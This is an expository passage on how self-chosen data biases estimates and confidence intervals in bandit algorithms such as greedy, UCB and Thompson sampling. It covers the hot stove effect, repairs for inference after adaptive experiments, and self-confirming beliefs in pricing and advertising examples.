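A Bayesian takes the size of the sample into account, and moves less from its prior after three observations than after twelve. This removes the bias in one sense. If we draw a new true value from the prior for each run, the average final estimate equals the prior mean, whatever the policy. This is because a Bayesian expects its next belief to equal its present one on average, so its beliefs form what mathematicians call a martingale. If the learner could predict that more data would raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already. This holds for any policy, because the learner knows its present belief when it decides how much more data to collect. It is also why an experimenter can't be sure of leading a Bayesian to a foregone conclusion.

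The table below shows this for option 1 in the three-trial example, with uniform priors. It groups the eight records by what the greedy learner sees of option 1.

| Option 1's results | Posterior mean | Probability if both true rates are 0.5 | Probability averaged over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, no second try | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two failures | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| One success, one failure | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
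| Two successes | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Weighting the posterior means by the last column gives 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 1/2, the prior mean. But 42% of these learners end up with a posterior mean below 1/2, and only 33% end up above it. Under the fixed timetable, which always tries option 1 twice, 33% end up below and 33% above.

Denrell finds the same lopsidedness in the two-period model. Suppose the true mean is drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner makes two observations, then ten more if its belief is positive or one more if it is negative. When the payoffs have standard deviation 1, 53.4% of learners finish with a belief below zero, and when they have standard deviation 5, 57.7% do. (Denrell gives the 5 as a variance, but a variance of 5 would produce 55.9%.) Denrell proves that most learners end below the prior mean whenever the payoffs and prior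 are normal and a higher first belief leads to a larger second sample.

More than half of the learners in the model believe that their true mean is negative, although they all know that only half of all true means are. The average belief is still exactly zero. The pessimists have small samples, so their beliefs stay close to the prior, while the optimists have large samples and can move further from it. A majority of mildly low beliefs therefore balances a minority of more strongly high ones.

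The martingale property holds on average over the prior, but it may not hold at a particular true value. Even with a fixed sample, a Bayesian estimate is usually biased when the true value is far from the prior mean, because the prior pulls the estimate toward that mean. In one of Denrell's examples, the prior mean is 0 and the true value is 5, and the average belief after one observation is only 2.5. We can see what the choice of data adds to this bias by comparing the greedy policy with the timetable at the same true rates.

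If both rates are 0.5, the third column of the table gives an expected posterior mean for option 1 of

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{47}{96} \approx 0.490$$

Under the timetable it is 0.5. The policies differ only when option 1 fails and option 2 pays, which has probability $(1-\theta_1)\theta_2$. The greedy learner's estimate for option 1 then stays at 1/3. The timetable gives option 1 another try, after which the estimate averages $(1+\theta_1)/4$. The choice of data therefore shifts the expected estimate by

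$$(1-\theta_1)\,\theta_2\left(\frac13 - \frac{1+\theta_1}{4}\right) = \frac{(1-\theta_1)\,\theta_2\,(1-3\theta_1)}{12}$$

At rates of 0.5 this is −1/96, or about −0.010. That is a sixth of the bias in the plain average, because a Bayesian who has seen one failure estimates 1/3 rather than 0. The shift is positive if option 1's true rate is below 1/3. Another try would then have lowered the estimate further on average, so dropping the option leaves the belief higher than the timetable would. With true rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the shift is +0.026. Averaged over the uniform prior, the upward and downward shifts cancel exactly.

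So a Bayesian who trusts the prior has no reason to correct the estimates. But Bayesians who choose their own data underrate options that are in fact good, and by more than they would with a fixed sample.

### How large is the bias under UCB?

A few trials can exaggerate the problem, since the bias is usually largest early on. Wang and colleagues calculate its size in long runs of UCB policies. The best-known version, UCB1, adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$ to the average of an option that it has tried $n$ times by round $t$. They measure the bias in standard errors, through the statistic $Z = \sqrt{N}(\hat\mu-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the option's payoffs. With ordinary independent data, $Z$ averages zero. After $T$ rounds of UCB1, for an option that ties with others for best,

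$$E[Z] \approx -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log T}}\left(1-\frac1m\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of tied options.

The expected value of $Z$ shrinks toward zero very slowly as $T$ grows. With three tied options and a standard deviation of 0.99, it is about −0.18 after 1,000 rounds and −0.15 after 10,000. Halving the value at 1,000 rounds requires quadrupling $\log T$, which takes a trillion rounds.

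If one option is better than all the others, its estimate has almost no bias. The learner ends up trying it nearly all the time, so chance results barely affect how often it does so. When options tie, a lucky streak on one takes trials away from the others, so the number of trials each gets keeps depending on chance results. For clearly inferior options, the bias measured in standard errors also shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, but UCB1 tries them so few times that Wang and colleagues see the small sample as the main problem. Tied options are unusual because the bias persists even though each receives a fixed share of all the rounds.

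Exact ties are rare in practice, but the formula probably doesn't require them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for options whose means differ by much less than $\sqrt{2\log T/T}$, which is about 0.12 at 1,000 rounds.

The bias matters most for one-sided tests. Suppose a platform uses data from UCB1 to test whether a creator's average engagement is below some standard, when the true average is exactly at the standard. A 5% test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With normally distributed payoffs, three tied options and 1,000 rounds, the leading terms of the formula give a rate of 6.8%. After 10,000 rounds it is still 6.6%. A test for engagement above the standard has a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. The two errors largely cancel in a two-sided test, so ordinary symmetric intervals are more reliable here than one-sided conclusions.

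A policy can reduce the bias by giving a larger bonus for uncertainty, because the number of times it tries an option then depends less on small changes in that option's average. But a larger bonus also increases regret, the payoff lost by not having taken the best option throughout. Within this family of policies, regret grows with the square of the bonus, while the bias, measured in standard errors, falls in inverse proportion to the bonus, so halving the bias quadruples the regret.

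### When estimates run high

The negative-bias theorem applies when the option to report and the length of the run are both fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues show that dropping either condition can make the bias positive. They call a sampling rule optimistic if raising one of an option's results, with the rest of the pre-filled table unchanged, never reduces the number of times the learner tries that option. Optimistic sampling biases the averages downward, but stopping sooner when results are good biases them upward, as does picking an option to report because its results are good.

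The effect of choosing when to stop is easy to check with a single coin. If someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and then reports the share of heads, the expected share is 0.69. Half of all runs end after one toss with a share of 1, and runs with many tails are too rare to offset them.

Choosing what to report can affect estimates just as strongly. In the three-trial example with true rates of 0.5, each option's average has an expected value of 0.4375. If the learner reports only the higher of the two averages, the expected value of the report is 0.6875. Both calculations use the same eight records. An option's average tends to be high in the runs where it wins and low in the runs where it loses, and reporting only the winner's average leaves out the losing runs. A company that quotes the result for its best treatment may therefore overstate the effect, even though the same trial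 tends to understate the effect of each treatment considered separately.

In real experiments these influences act together, and their combined effect is not obvious. Shin and colleagues study lil'UCB, an algorithm that looks for the best option. It samples like UCB, stops once the number of times it has tried one option reaches a set multiple of the total for all the others, and reports that option. They prove that the average for the reported option is always biased upward. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the options were further apart, because the algorithm then stopped sooner and had less data.

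Knowing the overall direction of the bias can also mislead an analyst about runs that ended in a particular way. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a company that tests prototypes of an online service. It accepts a prototype as soon as its average revenue crosses an upper boundary, and discards it if that hasn't happened by the end of the test. The averages are biased upward over all runs, but downward among discarded prototypes. An analyst who knew only the overall direction might wrongly infer that the discarded prototypes are even worse than their averages suggest.

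Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, but give up after three tails. The expected share of heads is 2/3, which is higher than the true probability of 1/2. In the runs where we give up, the share is always 0.

### Evidence from people

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, introduced the idea to research on organizations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They argued that a learner who repeats whatever has worked will be biased against risky and novel options, and so may look risk-averse without disliking risk. According to *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, the bias against risk arises because the riskier of two options with the same average more often gives a very poor payoff, and one such payoff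 can be enough to make the learner stop choosing it. This fits Denrell's two-period model, where the bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs.

The strength of the effect depends on how people learn. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* varied two features of a standard learning model, in which each payoff moves the estimate part of the way toward that payoff. The simulated learners avoided the risky option too much when they weighted recent payoffs heavily, nearly always chose the option with the higher estimate, or did both. Denrell and March had already noted that slower and less precise adaptation weakens the bias. They added that this protection has a drawback, because a learner who is slow to give up on good options is also slow to give up on bad ones.

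Experimenters can test this by showing some people the payoff of the option they didn't choose. Their evidence then no longer depends on their choices, so they should be more willing to take risks. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* did this with separate groups of participants. Those who saw only their own payoffs chose the risky option 44% of the time, against 47% for those who saw both payoffs (p = .026). This difference is in the predicted direction but small. Changes in the chance of the risky option's higher payoff had a much larger effect. Participants chose the risky option 55% of the time when that chance fell during the experiment and 35% when it rose.

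Learning from one's own choices doesn't always make people cautious. In an experiment in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, participants saw only the outcomes of the options they chose, and the gambles had two equally likely outcomes. They became risk-seeking when they could win and risk-averse when they could lose, whereas the hot stove effect alone would predict caution in both cases. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* adds that people who learn from experience usually act as if they gave rare events too little weight, but someone put off by a bad outcome acts as if they gave a rare event too much. The hot stove effect is therefore best seen as one of several influences on risk taking.

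The evidence on trust is more direct. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. Some learned afterwards how every person had behaved, some learned this only about the people they had trusted, and some got no feedback. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the others were, whether or not they were paid for accurate estimates. Those who got feedback on everyone became less cynical than the other two groups.

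This shows that feedback limited to the people one trusts does little to correct cynicism, but participants were already cynical when they arrived, so it doesn't show that such feedback made them cynical. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which reports later work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions another explanation: people may underestimate others because misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced suspicion. Both explanations could be true, since someone who starts out suspicious will also collect less evidence against the suspicion.

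A crowd's estimates can also run low. Denrell, citing 2018 work by Le Mens and colleagues, describes customers who avoid products with poor reviews and who review only what they buy. A product with unlucky early reviews then gets few new ones, and its low rating persists. Using the numbers from the two-period model, if two good first reviews lead to ten more and two bad ones lead to only one more, the average rating is 0.14 standard deviations too low, even if every reviewer is honest and nobody reviews more than once. Later buyers can give less weight to a rating based on three reviews than to one based on twelve, but they can't correct the bias by reading the reviews more carefully.

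Self-chosen data can also make identical groups look different. Suppose that 90% of encounters go well with members of either of two groups, A and B. A greedy learner with uniform priors starts with group A and stays with it as long as its estimate for A is at least 1/2, the prior estimate for B. There is an 89% chance that it never tries group B. In that case, its estimate for A approaches 0.9 while its estimate for B remains at 0.5. A careful Bayesian would regard the estimate for B as little more than a guess, but someone who looks only at which group the learner rates higher will wrongly conclude that group A is better.

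In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue that this process can produce stereotypes without any prejudice, memory limits or real group differences. They found that false beliefs about group differences emerge even under Thompson sampling, which explores much more than a greedy learner. The preprint, *Inaccurate Stereotypes from Rational Exploration*, reports the same result in two online experiments with a total of 2,404 participants. If an early encounter with one group was rewarding enough, people had little reason to investigate the others, and came to see differences between groups that did not differ. The experiments do not show how much real-world stereotyping this process accounts for.

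## How accurate are the learner's stated margins of error?

The learner's margins of error are usually about right after a long run, but they can be too narrow when two or more options are tied or nearly tied for best. How much this matters depends on what the reader expects of a "95% interval", since Bayesian and frequentist intervals guarantee different things.

A Bayesian's 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Its Bayesian coverage, the probability that it contains a true value drawn from the prior, is 95% whatever policy the learner uses to choose data. A 95% confidence interval is held to a stricter standard, because its frequentist coverage must be at least 95% at every fixed true value, including values the prior makes unlikely.

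Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner makes one observation whose noise also has standard deviation 1. Its 95% credible interval is half the observation, plus or minus 1.39. The interval contains the true value in 99.4% of runs if that value is 0, 78% if it is 2, and 41% if it is 3. Averaged over true values drawn from the prior, this coverage is exactly 95%. With 100 independent observations, coverage at a true value of 3 rises to 94%, because the data outweigh the prior.

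The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that this happens generally. With a large independent sample, and a prior that is continuous and positive at the true value, the posterior is close to a normal curve centered on the usual estimate (here the sample average), with the usual standard error as its standard deviation. The prior then has little effect, or "washes out", and the credible interval is almost the same as the textbook confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

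### Bernstein–von Mises for self-chosen data

Earlier extensions of the theorem to dependent data required the learner to gather information about all the unknowns at roughly comparable rates. Good bandit policies violate this, since they try the best option nearly all the time and the others only rarely. Du and colleagues proved a version in 2025 that covers them. For a bandit problem with normal payoffs of known variance, it has two main conditions:

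- The number of tries of every option must grow without limit. (A learner that abandons an option for good breaks this condition.)
- The prior density must be continuous, bounded and positive at the true values.

The posterior for each option then approaches a normal curve centered on that option's average $\hat\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ tries. Du and colleagues prove similar results for yes-or-no payoffs and for options whose payoffs depend on context.

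The policy cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving a likelihood that, as a function of an option's mean, is a normal curve that narrows as $N$ grows. The posterior is proportional to this curve times the prior. Once the curve is narrow enough, the prior is nearly constant across it and has almost no effect on the posterior's shape.

The prior's influence fades slowly for options that the learner rarely tries. *Thompson sampling* (Han, 2026) shows that when an option's mean is $\Delta$ below the best, Thompson sampling with normal posteriors typically tries it about $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds. If $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, that is about 18 tries in 10,000 rounds and 28 in a million. A standard normal prior then counts as much as one observation, so after 10,000 rounds it still has about 5% of the weight in the estimate of that option's mean.

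Du and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated a UCB policy with two options over 10,000 rounds. The posterior approached the normal curve fastest when the options were equally good, and more slowly the more they differed in quality.

Equal options are also where the intervals fail. The theorem shows that the credible interval matches the textbook interval, but not that the textbook interval has the right coverage. Correct coverage requires the statistic $Z = \sqrt{N}(\hat\mu-\mu)/\sigma$ to follow a standard normal distribution over repeated runs, and it may not when $N$ depends on the results. Each run's posterior can be almost perfectly normal even if the centers of the posteriors, compared across runs, are not normally distributed around the true mean.

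Du and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling in two batches of 10,000 trials, with 200,000 simulations for each setting. The posterior was closest to normal when the two options were equal. Yet the 95% credible interval for the difference between them had the wrong coverage only when that difference was near zero, where coverage was too high at some values and too low at others.

The error can be small when there are only two batches. Coverage is about 94.4% if the options are exactly equal, the batches are large and the assignment probabilities are unrestricted. Coverage is worse when the learner updates after every trial.

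### Stability

Lai and Wei identified the missing condition, stability, in 1982. A policy is stable if the number of tries of each option, divided by some number fixed in advance, approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Someone who knew the true payoffs could then predict the sample sizes before the run began. Under this condition, the random $N$ in the formula for $Z$ behaves like a constant, and $Z$ is approximately normal by a version of the central limit theorem. Textbook intervals therefore have the right coverage in long runs, and so do credible intervals, by Du and colleagues' theorem.

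Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that Thompson sampling can fail this condition with only two batches when two options are equally good. In the first batch, the learner gives each option to half of the participants. It then computes the posterior probability that option 1 is better, and assigns option 1 with that probability in the second batch. If the options are equally good, this probability is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, for the same reason that a p-value is uniform when the null hypothesis is true. The second batch is therefore as likely to be split near 95–5 as near 50–50, however large the first batch is.

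If one option is better, a large first batch will reveal it, and the second batch becomes predictable.

The same thing happens when the learner updates after every trial. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, write out the probability that Thompson sampling picks option 1 next, for two equal options with normal payoffs of standard deviation 1:

$$P(\text{option 1 next}) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right)$$

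Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t$ is the number of trials so far, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the errors in the two averages, measured in standard errors. The errors in the averages shrink as data accumulate, but $W_1$ and $W_2$ don't, because the standard errors shrink at the same rate. Suppose the learner has tried both options equally often, and option 1's average is one standard error too high while option 2's is one too low. The formula gives a 92% chance of picking option 1 next, whether the learner has tried each option 50 times or 50,000.

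An extreme case shows how random the split of trials between two options can be. Suppose both options pay every time, and the learner starts with uniform priors. After $s_1$ successes on option 1 and $s_2$ on option 2, Thompson sampling picks option 1 with probability $(s_1+1)/(s_1+s_2+2)$. This is a classic urn process, in which every possible split is equally likely, so after 100 trials the learner is as likely to have tried option 1 five times as fifty times. Kalvit and Zeevi's *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) proves this uniform limit for identical yes-or-no options. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) simulated 10,000 runs with equally good options whose payoffs were normally distributed, and the split also looked roughly uniform.

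UCB1 avoids this problem because its uncertainty bonus is large compared with the noise in the averages and pushes equal options toward equal shares. Assigning participants in batches can bring the problem back. Zhang and colleagues show that batched versions of UCB and ε-greedy are also unstable when the options are equal, because one option's small random lead at the start of a batch affects assignments throughout that batch.

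Zhang and colleagues point out that near ties cause the same trouble as exact ties, which may be rare. For any batch size, some nonzero difference between the options is small enough to make the normal approximation poor. With 10,000 observations on each option and payoffs of standard deviation 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, so a difference of 0.01 is practically a tie.

### How far off are the error rates?

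Han works out the long-run distribution of $Z$ when options tie for best under Thompson sampling. For two tied options, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from −2.57 to 1.90, instead of −1.96 to 1.96. Interpolating between Han's simulated percentiles suggests that a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 90% of the time. It lies entirely below the truth in about 7.5% of runs and entirely above it in a little over 2%, which fits the general tendency of these estimates to run low.

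In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) describe using Thompson sampling in three university courses to choose which hints or explanations students saw with their homework. The instructors liked getting better material to students quickly, but worried about what they could conclude from the results. The researchers then simulated experiments of this kind, with two options and yes-or-no outcomes.

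When the options were equally good, a standard test at the 5% level found a false difference in up to 13% of experiments that used Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling also made real differences harder to detect. With success rates of 45% and 55%, the test's power (its chance of detecting the difference) was 80% when each student had an equal chance of getting either option, but 56% under Thompson sampling, because the learner had collected too little data on the worse option to show that it was worse. Other tests, including one based on Bayes factors, had similar problems.

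A learner's intervals can be inaccurate even when its estimates are unbiased. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reports simulated clinical trials in which treatment and control did not differ. Every method gave an unbiased estimate of the difference, because by symmetry the downward biases in the two groups cancel. But under every method except equal randomization, the intervals contained the true difference too rarely.

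### Repairs after the data are in

Zhang and colleagues compare the two options within each batch, divide each difference by its standard error, add up the results and divide the sum by the square root of the number of batches. The assignment probability changes from batch to batch in response to earlier results, but it is fixed by the time a batch begins, so each standardized difference is approximately normal if the batch is large. The combined statistic is approximately normal too, whether or not the two options are equally good.

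This method requires large batches, and the learner must keep assigning some participants to each option. It also loses some statistical power because it never compares results from different batches. Suppose there are two batches of equal size, and option 1 goes to half of the first and a tenth of the second. To detect a small difference, the batch method needs about 31% more participants than pooling all the data would need if pooling were valid. However, the batch method still works if everyone's results drift over time, as when students lose interest during a course, provided that the difference between the options stays the same.

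Williams and colleagues found that weighting each result by the inverse of its assignment probability, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does, removed much of the bias but barely changed the false-positive rate or the power. Correcting the estimate's average does not make its distribution normal, and a few heavily weighted results can make the estimate noisy.

Hadad and colleagues refined inverse weighting by also multiplying each weighted result by the square root of its assignment probability. The variance of an inverse-weighted result is roughly proportional to one over that probability, so the extra factor makes the variance roughly constant. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, with batches of 25 and assignment probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, this method gave too many false positives in small experiments, and the batch method was more reliable below about 300 participants. From 500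 participants on, the refined weighting had the right error rate and slightly more power than the batch method, as long as payoffs did not change over time. Both kinds of weighting require a log of the assignment probabilities, and neither can help if the policy does not randomize.

An analyst can replace the normal distribution with the correct one. Han's percentiles imply that, for two tied options, a 95% interval should extend 1.90 standard errors below the average and 2.57 above it. (Han's printed formula swaps these distances, apparently by mistake.) This interval is only 14% wider than the usual one. However, the analyst has to know which options tie for best, and the theory treats options as either exactly tied or clearly separated.

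Williams and colleagues instead simulated their experiment many times with equal options and used the results to set the threshold for significance. This brought false positives back to 5%, but power fell to 17%. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) develops a related approach that raises the assumed means of the competing options in the simulations. The simulated learner then tries the option of interest less often, which widens the simulated distribution and guards against false positives. Both approaches require that the analyst can rerun the learner's policy.

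**Use intervals that are always valid.** Some intervals hold for any policy and at any stopping time, with no need for stability or large samples. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, which for two options with known standard deviation $\sigma$ extends either side of an option's average by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+N}{N^2}\left(1+2\log\frac{2\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\right)}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the intervals for both options contain the true values throughout the run. For $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 tries, the margin is 0.124, twice the usual 0.062. Reducing it to 0.062 takes about 4,400 tries. Zhang and colleagues found that tests based on these intervals had much less power than the methods that rely on large-sample approximations. The intervals suit an experimenter who wants to monitor the results continuously and can collect the extra data.

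### Changing the learner

Thompson sampling can also be stabilized by modifying it before collecting any data. Halder and colleagues multiply the posterior variance by a factor $\gamma$ when drawing the values that determine the next choice. The learner then acts as if it were less certain than it is, so leads that arise by luck have less effect on its choices. In the formula for the probability of picking option 1, the whole expression inside $\Phi$ is divided by $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 9.7$, the 92% probability in the earlier example falls to 67%. As $\gamma$ grows, the probability approaches 50%, and the options end up being chosen equally often.

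Halder and colleagues used this factor in a simulation with four options, two of them tied for best, over 10,000 rounds. The usual intervals then had close to the stated coverage for every option, at levels from 75% to 99%. Their proof applies to at most two tied options and requires $\gamma$ to grow with the length of the run, within certain limits. Yan and Zhong extended the proof to any number of tied options and showed that $\gamma$ can grow as slowly as one likes.

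A larger $\gamma$ makes the learner spend more time on inferior options. For an option whose mean is 1 below the best, with payoffs of standard deviation 1, Yan and Zhong's formula gives about 135 tries in 10,000 rounds when $\gamma$ is 9.7, against 18 for ordinary Thompson sampling. In theory, the extra time can be much smaller, because a slowly growing factor is enough for accurate coverage in the limit. In their simulations, however, small factors left coverage below 95%. Their recommended factor, $(1+\log\log T)^2$, is already 9.5 at 3,200 rounds. It brought coverage close to 95%, and larger factors increased regret with little further benefit.

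Yan and Zhong also analyze a version that leaves the variance unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus to each draw, with the largest bonus for the least-tried option. Its benefits and drawbacks were similar. In a test of whether two options were equal, both versions kept false positives near 5% and detected real differences more often than ordinary Thompson sampling did. This improvement comes from trying inferior options more often, which is easier to justify when it means showing someone a less appealing headline than when it means giving a patient a worse drug.

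A more Bayesian remedy is to give the hypothesis that the options do not differ its own prior probability, so that the learner has less reason to favor one option on weak evidence. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* reports that raising this prior probability reduced false positives to some extent and often restored some of the lost power.

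### Is coverage at a fixed truth the right test?

A Bayesian can reply that the learner doesn't need these repairs. The learner doesn't know the true value, so it has no particular reason to care about coverage at one value rather than average coverage over the values it considers plausible, and its credible intervals have the correct average coverage. Du and colleagues add that in long runs the average is correct even if the prior is somewhat wrong, provided that the prior doesn't rule out values that could be true. They suggest that this may explain their simulation results near zero, where coverage that is too high at some differences must make up for coverage that is too low at others.

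Averaging over the prior also makes near ties look unimportant, because they are rare. If each option's mean has a standard normal prior, the probability that the two means differ by less than 0.028 (two standard errors, with 10,000 observations on each option) is about 1.6%. Coverage that is a few points too low in that range hardly affects the average.

This is a good reply for a company that tests thousands of headlines and wants its intervals to be right on average, as long as its prior resembles the real spread of differences. But many product changes may have no effect. If such ties are common, the company's average coverage will get worse too, and a Bayesian has good reason to replace the smooth prior with one that allows for ties.

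The reply is less convincing to a regulator reading an adaptive drug trial, who has to decide about one drug, may not share the company's prior, and especially wants to avoid approving a drug that does nothing. Ordinary Thompson sampling is unstable when two options are exactly tied, as they are when a drug works no better than the placebo. At the highest false-positive rate Williams and colleagues found, 13 of every 100 useless drugs would test as significantly different from the placebo, instead of 5, and about half of those would appear better. Du and colleagues themselves warn practitioners not to assume that credible intervals from self-chosen data have the right coverage at every fixed truth.

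A Bayesian trial can still satisfy such a regulator if its designers check the error rates in advance. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* (2021) does this for several Bayesian designs with up to 200 patients. Each design counts a new treatment as better only if the posterior probability that it beats the control by more than 5 percentage points is at least 95%. When the treatments were equal, the false-positive rate was between 0.7% and 2.5%, depending on the design. Most of the designs detected a truly better treatment about 70% of the time.

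## Can a learner with a correct model stay wrong forever?

A learner with a correct model can stay wrong forever if it settles on an action whose results fit its mistaken belief as well as they fit the truth. The simplest case is a greedy learner that drops an option after bad luck and never gets more data on it. More surprisingly, a learner can also get stuck when it knows how the results of one action bear on all the others, so that any observation might teach it about actions it does not take.

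### Two demand curves that cross

Suppose a seller knows that demand follows one of two straight lines. At a price of $p$, average daily sales are either $10 - p$ (the steep curve) or $6.4 - 0.4p$ (the shallow curve). Actual sales vary randomly around the average in the same way under both curves. The product costs nothing to make, so the seller wants to maximize price times sales. The best price is 5 under the steep curve, which brings in 25 a day, and 8 under the shallow curve, which brings in 25.6.

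The curves cross at a price of 6, where both predict average sales of 4. Any sales number at this price is equally probable under both curves, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the seller's belief about which curve is true.

A myopic seller who gives the steep curve probability $q$ expects average sales of $(6.4 + 3.6q) - (0.4 + 0.6q)\,p$, and therefore charges

$$p(q) = \frac{6.4 + 3.6q}{2\,(0.4 + 0.6q)}$$

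At $q = 4/9$ the numerator is 8 and the denominator is 4/3, so the price is exactly 6. A seller with this belief charges 6, learns nothing, and charges 6 again the next day. Each day it earns 1 less than the possible 25 if the steep curve is true, and 1.6 less than the possible 25.6 if the shallow curve is true.

A belief is self-confirming if it correctly predicts the results of the action it leads the learner to choose, even if it is wrong about other actions. The seller's belief is self-confirming because the seller expects to sell 4 a day at a price of 6, and does.

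A seller is unlikely to start with a belief of exactly 4/9, but *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) showed that sellers who start elsewhere can end up at such a belief. In their model, customers arrive one at a time and each either buys or doesn't. We can fit the example to this model by dividing both curves by 10, so that they give the probability that a customer buys. The best prices and the crossing point stay the same.

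A seller who starts with a belief of 0.5 charges 5.86. A customer buys at that price with probability 0.414 under the steep curve and 0.406 under the shallow one, so a purchase raises the belief only to 0.505 and a refusal lowers it to 0.496. The steps get smaller as the price approaches 6. When the belief is 0.45, one customer changes it by less than 0.001. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both demand curves are straight lines, the belief can converge to the trap but can never cross it.

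This makes it possible to calculate the chance of getting stuck. A seller who starts at 50% can end only at 4/9 or at certainty that the steep curve is true. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals its present one, so the chance $s$ of getting stuck satisfies

$$\tfrac12 = \tfrac49\, s + 1\cdot(1-s)$$

which gives $s = 0.9$. The formula in Harrison and colleagues breaks this down by curve. The seller is certain to get stuck if the shallow curve is true, and has an 80% chance of getting stuck if the steep one is.

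If 50 of 100 such sellers face each curve, then on average 40 of those facing the steep curve get stuck, along with all 50 facing the shallow one. The steep curve is therefore true for 40 of the 90 stuck sellers, so the 4/9 probability they assign to it is accurate, though it will never get any better.

The losses add up, however. In a numerical example with similar curves, Harrison and colleagues found that a myopic seller lost about 27 customers' worth of the best possible profit over the first 500 customers, and kept losing at a steady rate. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) describes a real situation that resembles the trap, in which banks often keep the interest rate on a consumer loan fixed for long periods. The banks know very well how customers respond to that rate but may be unsure how customers would respond to others.

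Some pairs of curves create no trap. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two S-shaped demand curves, where the seller's expected profit has one peak at a low price and another at a high price. When the belief passes 0.54, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller therefore never charges 0.95, the price at which the curves cross, and quickly learns which curve is true.

A seller can also avoid the trap by always charging the best price for whichever curve fits the data better so far. Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao (2012) analyze this policy in *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty*. In our example, the seller would charge only 5 or 8, and the curves differ at both prices. Its total loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. The Bayesian seller gets stuck because it averages the two curves, and the best price for the average can be the one price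 where the curves are equal.

### From two curves to every straight line

With two possible curves, only one price can trap the seller. If the seller considers every straight demand line possible, many prices can. Suppose the steep curve, $10 - p$, is true. A seller who believes that demand is $8 - \tfrac23 p$ charges 6, expects to sell 4 and does. A seller who believes that it is $6 - \tfrac37 p$ charges 7, expects to sell 3 and does. Many lines pass through any single point, so sales at one price can never show which line is true.

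Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, ask whether a learner that keeps adjusting its action will escape this problem. In each period, their learner chooses an action $x$ from an interval and observes

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The learner knows that this equation is correct. It does not know the intercept $\alpha$ or the slope $\beta$, and starts with a joint normal prior that rules out no values of either. It updates by Bayes' rule and chooses each action on the basis of its posterior.

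Their main example is a firm that spends $x$ on advertising, sells $y$ and earns $y - x^2/2$. The intercept is the firm's baseline, what it would sell without advertising. If the firm estimates the slope to be $b$, it maximizes its expected profit by spending $b$. Suppose the true baseline and slope are both 10. The firm should then spend 10, which gives average sales of 110 and an average profit of 60.

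Now suppose the firm believes the slope is 8 and the baseline is 26. It spends 8 and predicts sales of $26 + 8 \times 8 = 90$. True average sales at that level are $10 + 10 \times 8$, which is also 90. The firm earns 58, just as it expected, and has no reason to suspect it could earn 60.

Every pair of estimates on the curve $a = 10 + 10b - b^2$, where $a$ is the believed baseline, confirms itself in the same way:

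| Believed slope, and spending | Believed baseline | Predicted and actual average sales | Profit | Loss compared with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 60 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 26 | 90 | 58 | 2 |
| 9 | 19 | 100 | 59.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 (the truth) | 10 | 110 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | −14 | 130 | 58 | 2 |

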